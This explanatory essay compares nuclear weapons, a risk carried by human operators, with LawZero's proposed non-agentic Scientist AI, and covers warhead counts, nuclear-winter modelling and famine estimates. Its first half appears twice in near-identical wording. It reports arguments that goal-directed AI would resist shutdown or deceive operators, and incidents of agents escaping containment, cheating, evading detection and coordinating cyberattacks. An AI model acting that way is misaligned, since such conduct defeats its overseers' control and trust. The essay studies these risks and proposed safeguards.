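# Nuclear weapons as a precedent for catastrophic risk carried entirely by human operators

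## What is an operator-driven risk, and why compare nuclear weapons with scientific AI?

Nuclear weapons are explosive devices that release energy by splitting atomic nuclei or fusing them together. The United States keeps part of its arsenal on Minuteman III missiles in underground silos, where a warhead can sit for decades. To launch one, a president has to give an order, officers have to pass it on and a crew has to carry it out. Nuclear weapons could kill on a scale that few other technologies approach, but they have no aims of their own, so any such catastrophe would depend on the people and organisations that hold them.

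An operator is the person, organisation or state that decides how to use a technology, such as a head of government, an air force or two officers in a launch bunker. Operator-driven risk arises only through what operators do, what they fail to do, or what events and other people lead them into, because the technology has no intentions of its own. With nuclear weapons, a leader can order a first strike, an army can guard its weapons badly, or a faulty sensor can lead a government to retaliate against an attack that never happened.

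Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns a different danger, that the AI itself will pursue a goal nobody chose for it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) argues that an AI system with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running, since it cannot reach the goal if it is switched off. Such a system might deceive its operators or resist them. Nuclear warheads have no goals, so the technicians in Russia and the United States who dismantle old ones every year face no resistance from the weapons themselves.

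A global catastrophe is harm on a worldwide scale, such as the deaths of hundreds of millions of people. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. A war that killed 500 million people but left the rest able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. Both terms describe the severity of a harm, which Bengio and colleagues treat separately from its likelihood. An improbable event can deserve as much worry as a probable one if its consequences are bad enough.

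### The arsenals in 2026

A nuclear arsenal consists of warheads; the missiles, submarines and aircraft that deliver them; and the storage sites, sensors and communications that serve both. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes the most widely cited public count of warheads. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of its latest yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that nine states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, available for use. Most of the rest were retired Russian and American weapons awaiting dismantlement. Russia and the United States together own almost 86 per cent of all warheads.

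Of the usable warheads, about 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft, and the rest were in central storage. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads were on high operational alert on ballistic missiles, so crews could launch them at short notice. Nearly all of those were Russian or American, with smaller numbers in France and the UK. For a risk that depends on human operators, the alert figure may be the most informative, because it shows how many warheads could be detonated with few human steps after a decision to launch. China has around 620 warheads but apparently stores the vast majority of them apart from their launchers, so firing them would take many more steps by many more people.

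The world total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads faster than new ones are added. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the press release for its yearbook, predicts that the total will probably start rising in the coming years. The usable stockpile has already grown, by roughly 130 warheads in the year to January 2026, though part of that increase comes from a reassessment of Russian deployments. All these figures are somewhat uncertain because Kristensen and Korda work from what they can observe of each state's forces and from estimates of how much fissile material (the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that every nuclear weapon needs) it has produced. They lost one official source in February 2026, when New START, the last treaty under which Russia and the United States declared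 their long-range forces to each other, expired without a replacement.

### Three ingredients of agency

It is easy to say that a warhead wants nothing, but saying the same of a computer program that answers questions in fluent English requires a more careful account of what wanting involves. LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025, gives one in *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which breaks agency into three properties, each a matter of degree. The 2025 paper had already used the same scheme and credited it to the AI researchers David Krueger and Max Tegmark.

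Affordances are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display a weight, whereas a language model with internet access can send emails, query databases and run code. Goal-directedness means preferring some outcomes to others and acting to bring about the preferred ones. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.

Fornasiere and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it favours one outcome over another even when nothing else distinguishes them. A chess engine is goal-directed because it favours winning. A program that sorts pictures into cats and dogs, and is trained only to fit the observed examples, favours neither animal. If its makers arbitrarily count mistakes about cats double, it acquires a rudimentary preference. By this definition, a language model trained only to predict human text is not goal-directed either, but it easily becomes so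 through further training on human approval or through scaffolding, which is code outside the model that queries it repeatedly and acts on its answers.

Fornasiere and colleagues do not place a bomb on these scales, but nothing prevents it:

| System | Affordances | Goal-directedness | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warhead | A single irreversible effect, which it does not choose | None | None |
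| Chess engine | Moves on a board | Strong, within the game | High at chess, absent elsewhere |
| Language model with tools | Wide: email, databases, code | Acquired through later training or scaffolding | Broad |
| Scientist AI, as designed | Narrow: probabilities and explanations | None intended | As high as possible |

People choose a missile's target, and its guidance system can neither change that target nor stop people from changing it before launch. The system does correct the missile's course towards the target in flight, which might count as slight goal-directedness, so the top row is open to a minor objection.

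The warhead's row does not reflect its destructive power, because affordances in this scheme are the options a system can choose among, and a warhead chooses nothing. The power belongs to whoever can set it off. A president with a warhead scores high on all three scales, because the president supplies the goals and intelligence and the warhead supplies the destructive power. A Scientist AI would supply intelligence instead, but the goals would still come from the person using it.

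LawZero's central safety claim, as Bengio and colleagues put it in 2025, is that a system needs all three properties to pose the dangers they describe, and that removing any one would deal with most kinds of loss-of-control risk. That seems right for loss of control. But a warhead lacks two of the three entirely and does not try to escape human control, yet it is among the most dangerous objects people have made. So from a low score for agency we can conclude that a machine will not turn against its operators, but we cannot conclude anything about what its operators might do with it.

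### The Scientist AI proposal

LawZero designed Scientist AI in response to leading AI companies now building their products as agents that plan and act for themselves. Bengio's September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, describes recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and launched cyberattacks nobody had asked for. Bengio's alternative is a non-agentic AI that answers questions and makes predictions without pursuing goals of its own. The name Scientist AI is slightly misleading. *The Case for Scientist AI*, LawZero's introduction for general readers, notes that human scientists have allegiances and biases, and compares the system instead to a network of theories that one can question.

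Its core component takes a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. For LawZero's example, "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", the answer might be 0.05. The 2025 paper called this component an inference machine, and by July 2026 it was called the Predictor. Ordinary language models also compute probabilities, but for which words come next, so they give a high probability to the words of a falsehood that many people repeat.

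In the 2025 design the probabilities come from weighing theories against each other by Bayes' rule:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × P(theory)

The first factor on the right measures how well a theory accounts for the observations. The second favours simplicity by falling exponentially with the length of the theory's description. In the usual version, each additional bit halves it. To answer a question, the system averages the answers of all the theories according to their weights. If two theories fit the data equally well and are equally simple, and one gives a 90 per cent chance that a new drug causes liver failure while the other gives none, the system should report 45 per cent. A system that settled on whichever theory it happened to find would report 90 or 0, with equal confidence either way. Nobody can run this calculation over every possible theory, so a neural network has to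 approximate it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that the relevant methods had so far worked only for short theories in particular domains.

Nothing described so far keeps the model from acquiring goals. Human writing is full of people pursuing goals, and a model that learns to imitate it may learn to pursue goals too. LawZero's remedy is to relabel the training data, a step it calls contextualization. It labels measurements, proofs and the results of running code as facts, and nearly everything else as a record of what a certain source said at a certain time. Fornasiere and colleagues ask what would happen if the internet filled up with pages asserting that the Earth is flat. A conventional model would drift towards agreeing. The Predictor, trained on the relabelled data, would only learn more about the people who write such pages, and would still use all the evidence to judge whether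 the Earth is flat.

Training rewards might also give an AI goals. LawZero gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil at the World Cup who can reliably forecast the result by predicting a defeat and then playing badly. A predictor rewarded for forecasts that come true has a similar incentive whenever its forecasts can influence events. The design therefore requires what LawZero calls consequence invariance, meaning that no training signal may depend on what happens in the world as a result of the system's answers. The Predictor learns only by matching a fixed body of data. It may still forecast the effects of its own answers, as it would anything else, and during training the questions take the hypothetical form "If you were to answer *q*, how probable would the event then be?" Fornasiere and colleagues concede that getting accurate answers to such hypotheticals is an open problem.

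Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turn the argument into a theorem. They call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it, even behind a safety check, would make some specified harm more probable than a set threshold allows. They then group all possible Predictors by how far each departs from the correct Bayesian answers, and bound the chance that training ends in a dangerous one:

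probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

*R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any of these groups before training. *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. If, for illustration, one Predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could raise the share at most a thousandfold, the bound would be one in a million. The argument for a tiny *R* is that a serious, sustained harm would require the Predictor to underestimate danger consistently across many separate questions, which a random network is very unlikely to do. The argument for a small *C* relies on consequence invariance, because nothing steers training toward the harmful pattern if it never takes the effects of answers into account.

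The inequality is proved, but the claim that *C* and *R* are small rests on argument and is more open to doubt. An agent-like process might emerge inside the network for reasons unrelated to any reward. The paper argues that such a process would either show up in the system's written explanations or require the kind of coordinated error that is improbable under the theorem, but it acknowledges that some internal beliefs might never be put into words. The theorem also covers only harm that originates in the Predictor, not deliberate misuse by humans.

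The 2025 paper lists three uses for the system. Scientists could use it to generate and test hypotheses, and developers could use it to build more capable AI. It could also act as a guardrail for other AI systems by estimating the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability is too high. Any agency these uses require would be in the scaffolding, where people can read and audit it. LawZero also expects to restrict which users may ask the system which questions.

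Much of this remains a plan. In the July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues state what contextualization must achieve but do not give a finished algorithm for it. The March paper describes work in progress, with tests of each component at increasing scale. However, LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to the project.

### How AI governance uses the nuclear comparison

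Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are common in policy debate, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) surveys 43 academic works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. These works cover the early years of a transformative technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. The usual reasons given for the comparison are the scale of possible harm, the mix of civilian and military uses, and the strategic importance of both technologies. The works also acknowledge large differences: AI is software, it develops quickly, private companies lead its development, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about its risks.

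Hatz argues that the comparison is useful despite these differences. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence, that help describe rivalry over AI. It widens the range of proposals that people will discuss seriously, because governments in the 1940s considered handing control of atomic energy to an international body. It also provides warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American version of that idea, which it saw as a way to preserve American dominance. Other countries might well reject a scheme that locked in one country's lead in AI.

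I would discount the favourable verdict somewhat. Hatz included only works that examine a nuclear case closely and make recommendations about AI, so authors who considered the comparison and gave up on it were unlikely to be included.

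## What is an operator-driven risk, and why compare nuclear weapons with scientific AI?

Nuclear weapons are explosives that release energy by splitting atomic nuclei or fusing them together. The United States keeps part of its arsenal on Minuteman III missiles in underground silos, where a warhead can sit for decades. The warhead does nothing until a president gives an order, officers pass it on and a crew carries it out. Nuclear weapons could kill on a scale that hardly any other technology approaches, and because they have no aims of their own, that could happen only through the people and organisations that hold them.

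An operator is a person, organisation or state that decides how to use a technology, such as a head of government, an air force or two officers in a launch bunker. Operator-driven risk arises only through what operators do, what they fail to do, or what events and other people lead them into, because the technology has no intentions of its own. With nuclear weapons, a leader can order a first strike, an army can guard its weapons badly, or a faulty sensor can lead a government to retaliate against an attack that never happened.

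Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns a different danger, in which the AI pursues a goal that nobody chose. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) argues that an AI system with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running, since it cannot reach the goal if it is switched off. Such a system might deceive or resist its operators. Nuclear warheads have no goals, so they have no reason to resist the technicians in Russia and the United States who dismantle old ones every year.

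A global catastrophe is harm on a worldwide scale, such as the deaths of hundreds of millions of people. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. A war that killed 500 million people and left the survivors able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. Both terms describe the severity of a harm, and Bengio and colleagues treat its likelihood separately. An improbable event can deserve as much worry as a probable one if its consequences are bad enough.

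### The arsenals in 2026

A nuclear arsenal consists of warheads, the missiles, submarines and aircraft that deliver them, and the storage sites, sensors and communications that support both. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes a standard public count of warheads. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in its latest yearbook, estimates that there were 12,187 warheads in January 2026, held by nine states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, available for use, and most of the rest were retired Russian and American weapons awaiting dismantlement. Russia and the United States own almost 86 per cent of all warheads.

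The nine states had deployed about 4,012 of the usable warheads with missiles and aircraft, and kept the rest in central storage. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads were on high operational alert on ballistic missiles, ready for crews to launch at short notice. Nearly all of those were Russian or American, with smaller numbers in France and the UK. The alert figure may be the most informative for a risk that depends on human operators, because warheads on alert need few human steps between a decision and a detonation. China has around 620 warheads but apparently stores the vast majority of them apart from their launchers, so firing them would take many more people and many more steps.

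The world total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads faster than new ones are added. SIPRI's yearbook press release, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), predicts that this trend will probably reverse in the coming years. The usable stockpile has already grown, by roughly 130 warheads in the year to January 2026, although part of that increase reflects a reassessment of Russian deployments. All these figures are somewhat uncertain because Kristensen and Korda work from observations of each state's forces and estimates of how much fissile material (the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that every nuclear weapon needs) it has produced. They lost one official source in February 2026, when New START, the treaty under which Russia and the United States declared their long-range forces, expired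 without a replacement.

### Three ingredients of agency

A warhead plainly wants nothing, but saying the same of a computer program that answers questions in fluent English requires a more careful account of what wanting involves. Researchers at LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025, offer one in *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which divides agency into three properties, each a matter of degree. The 2025 paper had already used the same scheme, building on work by the AI researchers David Krueger and Max Tegmark.

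Affordances are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display a weight, but a language model with internet access can send emails, query databases and run code. Goal-directedness means preferring some outcomes to others and acting to bring about the preferred ones. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.

Goal-directedness is the hardest of these terms to define. Fornasiere and colleagues define it as a break in symmetry, meaning that a system favours one of two outcomes even when nothing else separates them. A chess engine favours winning. A program that sorts pictures into cats and dogs, and whose training rewards only fitting the observed examples, favours neither animal, but it acquires a rudimentary preference if its makers arbitrarily give cats double weight. On this account, a language model trained only to predict human text is not goal-directed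 either. It easily becomes so through further training on human approval, or through scaffolding, which is code outside a model that queries it repeatedly and acts on its answers.

Fornasiere and colleagues do not place a bomb on these scales, but nothing prevents it:

| System | Affordances | Goal-directedness | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warhead | A single irreversible effect, which it does not choose | None | None |
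| Chess engine | Moves on a board | Strong, within the game | High at chess, absent elsewhere |
| Language model with tools | Wide: email, databases, code | Comes from later training or scaffolding | Broad |
| Scientist AI (the design) | Narrow: probabilities and explanations | None, if the design works | As high as possible |

One could quibble with the top row, because a missile's guidance system corrects its course towards a target in flight. If goal-directedness is a matter of degree, that might count as a small amount of it, although people chose the target and the guidance system cannot choose another.

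The warhead's row barely reflects its destructive power, because affordances in this scheme are the options a system can choose among, and a warhead makes no choices. The power belongs to whoever can set it off. A president and a warhead together score high on all three scales, because the president supplies the goals and intelligence and the warhead supplies the destructive power. A Scientist AI would supply intelligence instead, but the goals would still come from the person using it.

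The central safety claim, made by Bengio and colleagues in 2025, is that a system needs all three properties to pose the dangers they describe, and that removing any one would deal with most kinds of loss-of-control risk. That seems right for loss of control, since a warhead does not act against its operators. But a warhead lacks two of the three properties entirely and is still among the most dangerous objects people have made. So a low score for agency means that a machine will not turn against its operators, but they might still use it to do harm.

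### The Scientist AI proposal

Leading AI companies now build their products as agents that plan and act for themselves, and Scientist AI is a response to this. Bengio's September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* cites recent incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and worked together towards goals that nobody had set, including cyberattacks. Bengio's alternative is a non-agentic AI that answers and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. The name Scientist AI is slightly misleading. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, an introduction for general readers, notes that human scientists have allegiances and biases, and instead compares the core of the system to a network of theories that one can question.

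That core takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's example is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which it might return 0.05. The 2025 paper called the core an inference machine, and by July 2026 it was called the Predictor. Ordinary language models also compute probabilities, but for which words are likely to come next, so they can give a high probability to a falsehood that many people repeat.

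In the 2025 design the probabilities come from weighing theories against each other by Bayes' rule:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × P(theory)

The first factor on the right measures how well a theory accounts for the observations. The second favours simpler theories by falling exponentially with the length of the theory's description, and in the usual version it halves with each additional bit. To answer a question, the system averages the answers of all the theories according to their weights. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well and are equally simple, but one gives a 90 per cent chance that a new drug causes liver failure and the other gives none. The system should report 45 per cent. A system that relied on whichever theory it found would report 90 or 0, leaving out the uncertainty about which theory is right. Nobody can run this calculation over every possible theory,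 so a neural network has to approximate it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that the relevant methods had so far worked only for short theories in particular domains.

None of this yet keeps goals out of the model. Human writing is full of people pursuing goals, and a model that learns to imitate it may learn to pursue goals too. LawZero's remedy is to relabel the training data, a step it calls contextualization. This step labels measurements, proofs and the results of running code as facts, and nearly everything else as a record that a certain source said a certain thing at a certain time. Fornasiere and colleagues ask what would happen if the internet filled up with pages asserting that the Earth is flat. A conventional model would drift towards agreeing. From the relabelled data, the Predictor would mostly learn about the people who write such pages, and it would still have to infer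 the shape of the Earth from all the evidence.

Training rewards might also give a predictor goals. LawZero gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil at the World Cup who has to forecast the result, and who can reliably be right by predicting a defeat and then playing badly. A predictor rewarded for forecasts that come true has a similar incentive whenever its forecasts can influence events. The design therefore requires what LawZero calls consequence invariance, meaning that no training signal may depend on what happens in the world as a result of the system's answers. The Predictor learns only by matching a fixed body of data. It may still forecast the effects of its own answers, and during training these questions are hypothetical: if you were to answer *q*, how probable would the event then be? Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to such questions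 is an open problem.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turn the argument into a theorem. They call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it, even behind a safety check, would make some specified harm more probable than a set threshold allows. They then group all possible Predictors by how far each departs from the correct Bayesian answers, and bound the chance that training ends in a dangerous one:

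probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

*R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any of these groups before training starts, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. For example, if *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the bound would be one in a million. The argument for a tiny *R* is that a serious, sustained harm would require the Predictor to underestimate danger consistently across many separate questions, which a random network is very unlikely to do. The argument for a small *C* is consequence invariance, since training that never registers the effects of answers does not specifically favor the harmful pattern.

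The paper proves the inequality but only argues that *C* and *R* are small. A sceptic should question that argument, because an agent-like process might emerge inside the network for reasons unrelated to any reward. According to the paper, such a process would either show up in the system's written explanations or need the kind of coordinated error that the theorem makes improbable, though it acknowledges that some internal beliefs might never be put into words. The theorem covers only harm that originates in the Predictor, not deliberate misuse by humans.

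The 2025 paper lists three uses for the system. Scientists could use it to generate hypotheses and design experiments, and developers could use it to build even more capable AI. It could also act as a guardrail for other AI systems by estimating the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability were too high. Any agency these uses require would be in the scaffolding, where people can read and audit it. LawZero also expects to restrict which users may ask which questions.

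Much of this remains a plan. In the July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues state what contextualization must achieve but do not give a finished algorithm for it. The March paper describes work in progress, with tests of each component at increasing scale. However, LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to the project.

### How AI governance uses the nuclear comparison

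Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are common in policy debate. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) surveys 43 academic works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. These works cover the early years of a transformative technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. They usually justify the comparison by pointing to the scale of possible harm, the mix of civilian and military uses, and the strategic importance of both technologies. They also acknowledge large differences: AI is software, it develops quickly, private companies lead its development, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about its risks.

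Hatz argues that the comparison is useful despite these differences. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence, that help to describe rivalry over AI. It widens the range of proposals that people will discuss seriously, because statesmen and scientists in the 1940s considered handing atomic energy to an international body. It also provides warnings. For example, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American version of that idea, apparently because it looked like a way of making American dominance permanent, and a scheme that locked in one country's lead in AI might well fail for the same reason. Hatz's favourable conclusion probably needs some discounting, because Hatz included only works that engage closely with a nuclear case and make recommendations about AI. Authors who considered the comparison and abandoned it had little chance of being included.

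Hatz does not list the presence or absence of goals among the similarities or differences between nuclear weapons and AI. Yet this is the point on which the match depends most on the kind of AI. Nuclear weapons are a poor model for an agent that may do things no operator intended, but a much better one for a machine whose designers have tried to give it no intentions.

Nuclear weapons may show by example that a technology without goals can pose an existential risk. One clear case would refute the idea that only machines with their own aims can endanger humanity. If nuclear war would fall short of an existential catastrophe, the example is weaker, and how much weaker depends on how far short it would fall. If nuclear weapons do pose such a risk, the next question is what restrains their operators and whether the same restraints would work on scientific AI. States have relied mainly on command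 and control (the people, procedures and devices that control who can use a weapon), deterrence (preventing an act by threatening harm that outweighs its gain) and nonproliferation (limiting the number of states or groups that hold a weapon). These restraints developed around scarce physical objects held by a few governments. A trained AI model consists of numbers, called model weights, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it.

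## How much harm could nuclear weapons do?

How well nuclear weapons serve as an example of an existential risk depends on how many people a nuclear war would kill and what the survivors would have left. Explosions, fires and radiation would kill people in and around the targets. Cold and hunger could then kill people in countries far from any target, and in the most widely quoted estimates hunger causes at least nine deaths in ten.

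### Blast, fire and fallout

A nuclear explosion releases its energy as heat, a shock wave and radiation. The heat can burn people and start fires kilometres away. The shock wave brings down buildings and starts more fires in the wreckage. A weapon that explodes at or near the ground also throws up pulverised debris. The heavier particles fall back within a day as intensely radioactive fallout, while the finest ones travel much further and take much longer to come down.

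The Hiroshima bomb released as much energy as 15,000 tonnes of TNT, a yield of 15 kilotons. Most strategic weapons, which the United States and Russia keep for use against each other's homelands, now exceed 100 kilotons. Speakers at Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a meeting of scientists, lawyers and policymakers, said that a single 100-kiloton explosion could devastate a city for several kilometres around. They saw no realistic way for a health service to respond, partly because doctors and nurses would be among the casualties, as they were in Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

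The number of people a nuclear war would kill directly depends on how many weapons hit cities. Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and colleagues used a range of figures in a 2022 study of famine after nuclear war. At the low end, 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs on Indian and Pakistani cities kill 27 million people. At the high end, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons each, fired at the United States, Russia, China and four American allies, kill 360 million, which would be a global catastrophe even without a famine. These figures include only deaths from the explosions, and fallout would add to them.

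### How burning cities could cool the planet

In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks suggested that smoke from a nuclear war could block enough sunlight to change the climate. Richard Turco and colleagues modelled the idea the following year and named it nuclear winter.

The mechanism starts with fire. Where a lot of fuel burns at once, as it might in a dense city, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, whose heat drives a strong column of air and smoke upwards. Where there is less to burn, the wind pushes a line of flame along the ground and the smoke tends to stay lower.

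The height soot reaches matters because rain washes it out of the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, within days or weeks. Soot that reaches the stratosphere, which begins at around 12 kilometres, can stay for years. The fire doesn't have to carry it all the way up, because soot absorbs sunlight and warms the surrounding air, which rises and takes the soot with it. In *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia*, Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues (2019) point to forest fires in British Columbia in August 2017, whose smoke reached about 12 kilometres and then climbed above 20 within a few weeks. Those fires put up only a few tenths of a million tonnes of smoke, a few per cent of it soot. They are good evidence that sunlight can lift soot in this way, but they don't show how much soot a burning city would send up.

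Once the soot is high enough, winds spread it around the world, the surface darkens, and the land cools. This weakens monsoons, which depend on warm land drawing in moist air from a cooler ocean. The hot soot also warms the stratosphere, which destroys ozone and lets more ultraviolet light through.

Robock, Oman and Stenchikov (2007), in *Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals*, were the first to simulate nuclear winter with a model that joined the atmosphere to a full ocean and ran for ten years. In the simulation, they spread 150 million tonnes of smoke over the United States and Russia during one week in May, roughly the amount earlier studies implied for a war that used every weapon then in existence. The Earth's average surface temperature fell by 7 to 8 °C and stayed there for years, and after a decade it was still 4 °C down. For comparison,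 the world was about 5 °C colder than now at the depth of the last ice age. Global rainfall dropped by about 45 per cent. The daily minimum temperature stayed below freezing for more than a year in Iowa and more than two years in Ukraine.

Robock and colleagues also simulated 50 million tonnes of smoke, a third as much as in their larger scenario. This still produced about half of the cooling, so a smaller war or a smaller arsenal would reduce the damage less than proportionally.

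Twelve years later Coupe and colleagues repeated the 150-million-tonne case with a newer model that had finer resolution and allowed soot particles to stick together. Larger particles fall faster, and the soot took 3.5 years to shrink to about 37 per cent of its original amount, compared with 4.6 years in the older model. In the new model, global temperature was 9.5 °C below normal a year after the war. For the next few years it was 1 to 2 °C colder than in the old model, but it recovered sooner.

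The agreement between two quite different models is good evidence about how the climate would respond to 150 million tonnes of soot, but not that a war would produce that much, because both teams chose the amount beforehand. Coupe and colleagues started from an estimate that 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons, all aimed at urban areas, would emit 180 million tonnes. They rounded this down to 150 million, which allows for more of the soot to rain out early. They treated all of it as pure black carbon, although real smoke also contains organic compounds that might shorten its time in the atmosphere. They consider the greatest uncertainty to be how many weapons the two sides would use, how powerful they would be and where they would land, and climate research cannot reduce that uncertainty.

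### From failed harvests to famine

Xia and colleagues fed climate simulations of this kind into models of the world's main crops (maize, rice, soybeans and wheat) and ocean fisheries, then calculated how many calories each country would have left. The first five wars in the table are between India and Pakistan, and the last is between the United States, Russia and others.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Yield of each (kilotons) | Direct deaths | People without food at the end of year 2 |
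|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

With 5 million tonnes of soot, calories from these crops fall by 7 per cent over the first five years, a bigger drop than any since United Nations records began in 1961. With 150 million tonnes, they fall by around 90 per cent in the third and fourth years. The cold does most damage in the high northern latitudes, which include the grain belts of Russia and North America. Australia does best because its main crop is wheat, which grows there about as well as before or even better in the model.

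The last column depends heavily on the model's assumptions about people. In the model, everyone eats through the stored food in the first year, international food trade stops completely, and half of the grain now fed to animals goes to humans. Each country then gives as many people as it can 1,911 kilocalories a day, and everybody else gets nothing. Nobody switches to hardier crops or builds greenhouses. Those assumptions raise the toll, but the model also leaves out fuel and fertiliser shortages, ultraviolet damage and radioactive contamination, which would raise it further. It uses the 2010 population, about 6.7 billion in the countries covered, and does not subtract people who had already died in the war.

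The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the world ate all of its animal feed, wasted no food at home and shared all food equally, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot, the case in which the table shows 2.5 billion people without food. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn, 2026) cites modelling in which continued trade and rapid adaptation prevent many, potentially all, of the famine deaths. Jehn wrote it with researchers at ALLFED, an organisation that studies how to feed people after a global disaster. The adaptations include moving crops to warmer regions, farming seaweed and growing protein from single-celled organisms in bioreactors. In *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, Pham and colleagues (2022) designed balanced diets from such foods for the 150-million-tonne case.

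Jehn thinks that nothing in physics or current technology rules this out, and that the obstacles are trade, distribution and cooperation. Those are serious obstacles. In the 2007–08 rice crisis, a tiny shock by comparison, one country's export ban prompted others. In 2020, more than 700 million people were undernourished although farmers grew more than enough food for everyone. It seems safer to expect something closer to the pessimistic assumptions than to equal sharing, though probably not a complete end to trade.

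The harm from a nuclear war depends only partly on the warheads. The people who choose the targets determine how much urban area burns. Governments outside the war also affect who has enough to eat afterwards, because they decide whether to keep their ports open to food trade.

### The dispute over soot

The famine would happen only if soot reached the stratosphere, and a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, thinks most of it would not. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner et al., 2018) re-examined a war that Robock's group had already studied, in which India and Pakistan each detonate fifty 15-kiloton weapons. Earlier studies had assumed that about 5 million tonnes of soot would end up high in the atmosphere. The Los Alamos team instead simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rise of the smoke. The simulated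 fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the earlier figure, but the vast majority of it never reached the stratosphere. The effect on global temperature was small, mostly in the high Arctic, and faded into ordinary variation within five years. None of the runs produced a nuclear winter.

When the Los Alamos team also ran its climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot in the upper troposphere, as the earlier studies had, it found about the same cooling. So the two sides broadly agree on how the climate would respond to that much soot, but disagree about the fires that would produce it. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) compares the two sets of assumptions and attributes the groups' different conclusions to how each treats the source of the soot and the type of fire.

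Robock's *Climatic Consequences of Nuclear Conflict*, a running list of the Rutgers group's work, includes a formal reply from 2019. In it, the group argues that Los Alamos simulated the wrong kind of fire. The simulated target resembled a suburb, with much less to burn than a dense city, and the winds were strong enough to drive flames along the ground that might otherwise have merged into a firestorm. The simulation covered only 40 minutes and used dry air, which left out the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses in a rising plume, lifting the smoke higher. Reisner's team answered with a run that used a far heavier fuel load. By the team's account, this run produced a firestorm but still sent very little soot into the stratosphere. Jehn points out that the Los Alamos data and code are hard to obtain, so outsiders cannot easily check either result.

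*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman et al., 2020), by a third group, simulates the same war with one model for the individual fire plumes and another for the global climate. According to ZME Science's summary, the world would cool by 1 to 1.5 °C if the weapons set fire to dense urban areas, and hardly at all if they hit only suburbs. If that is right, much of the disagreement is about how much combustible material there is per square metre in the cities a war would target, which can be measured.

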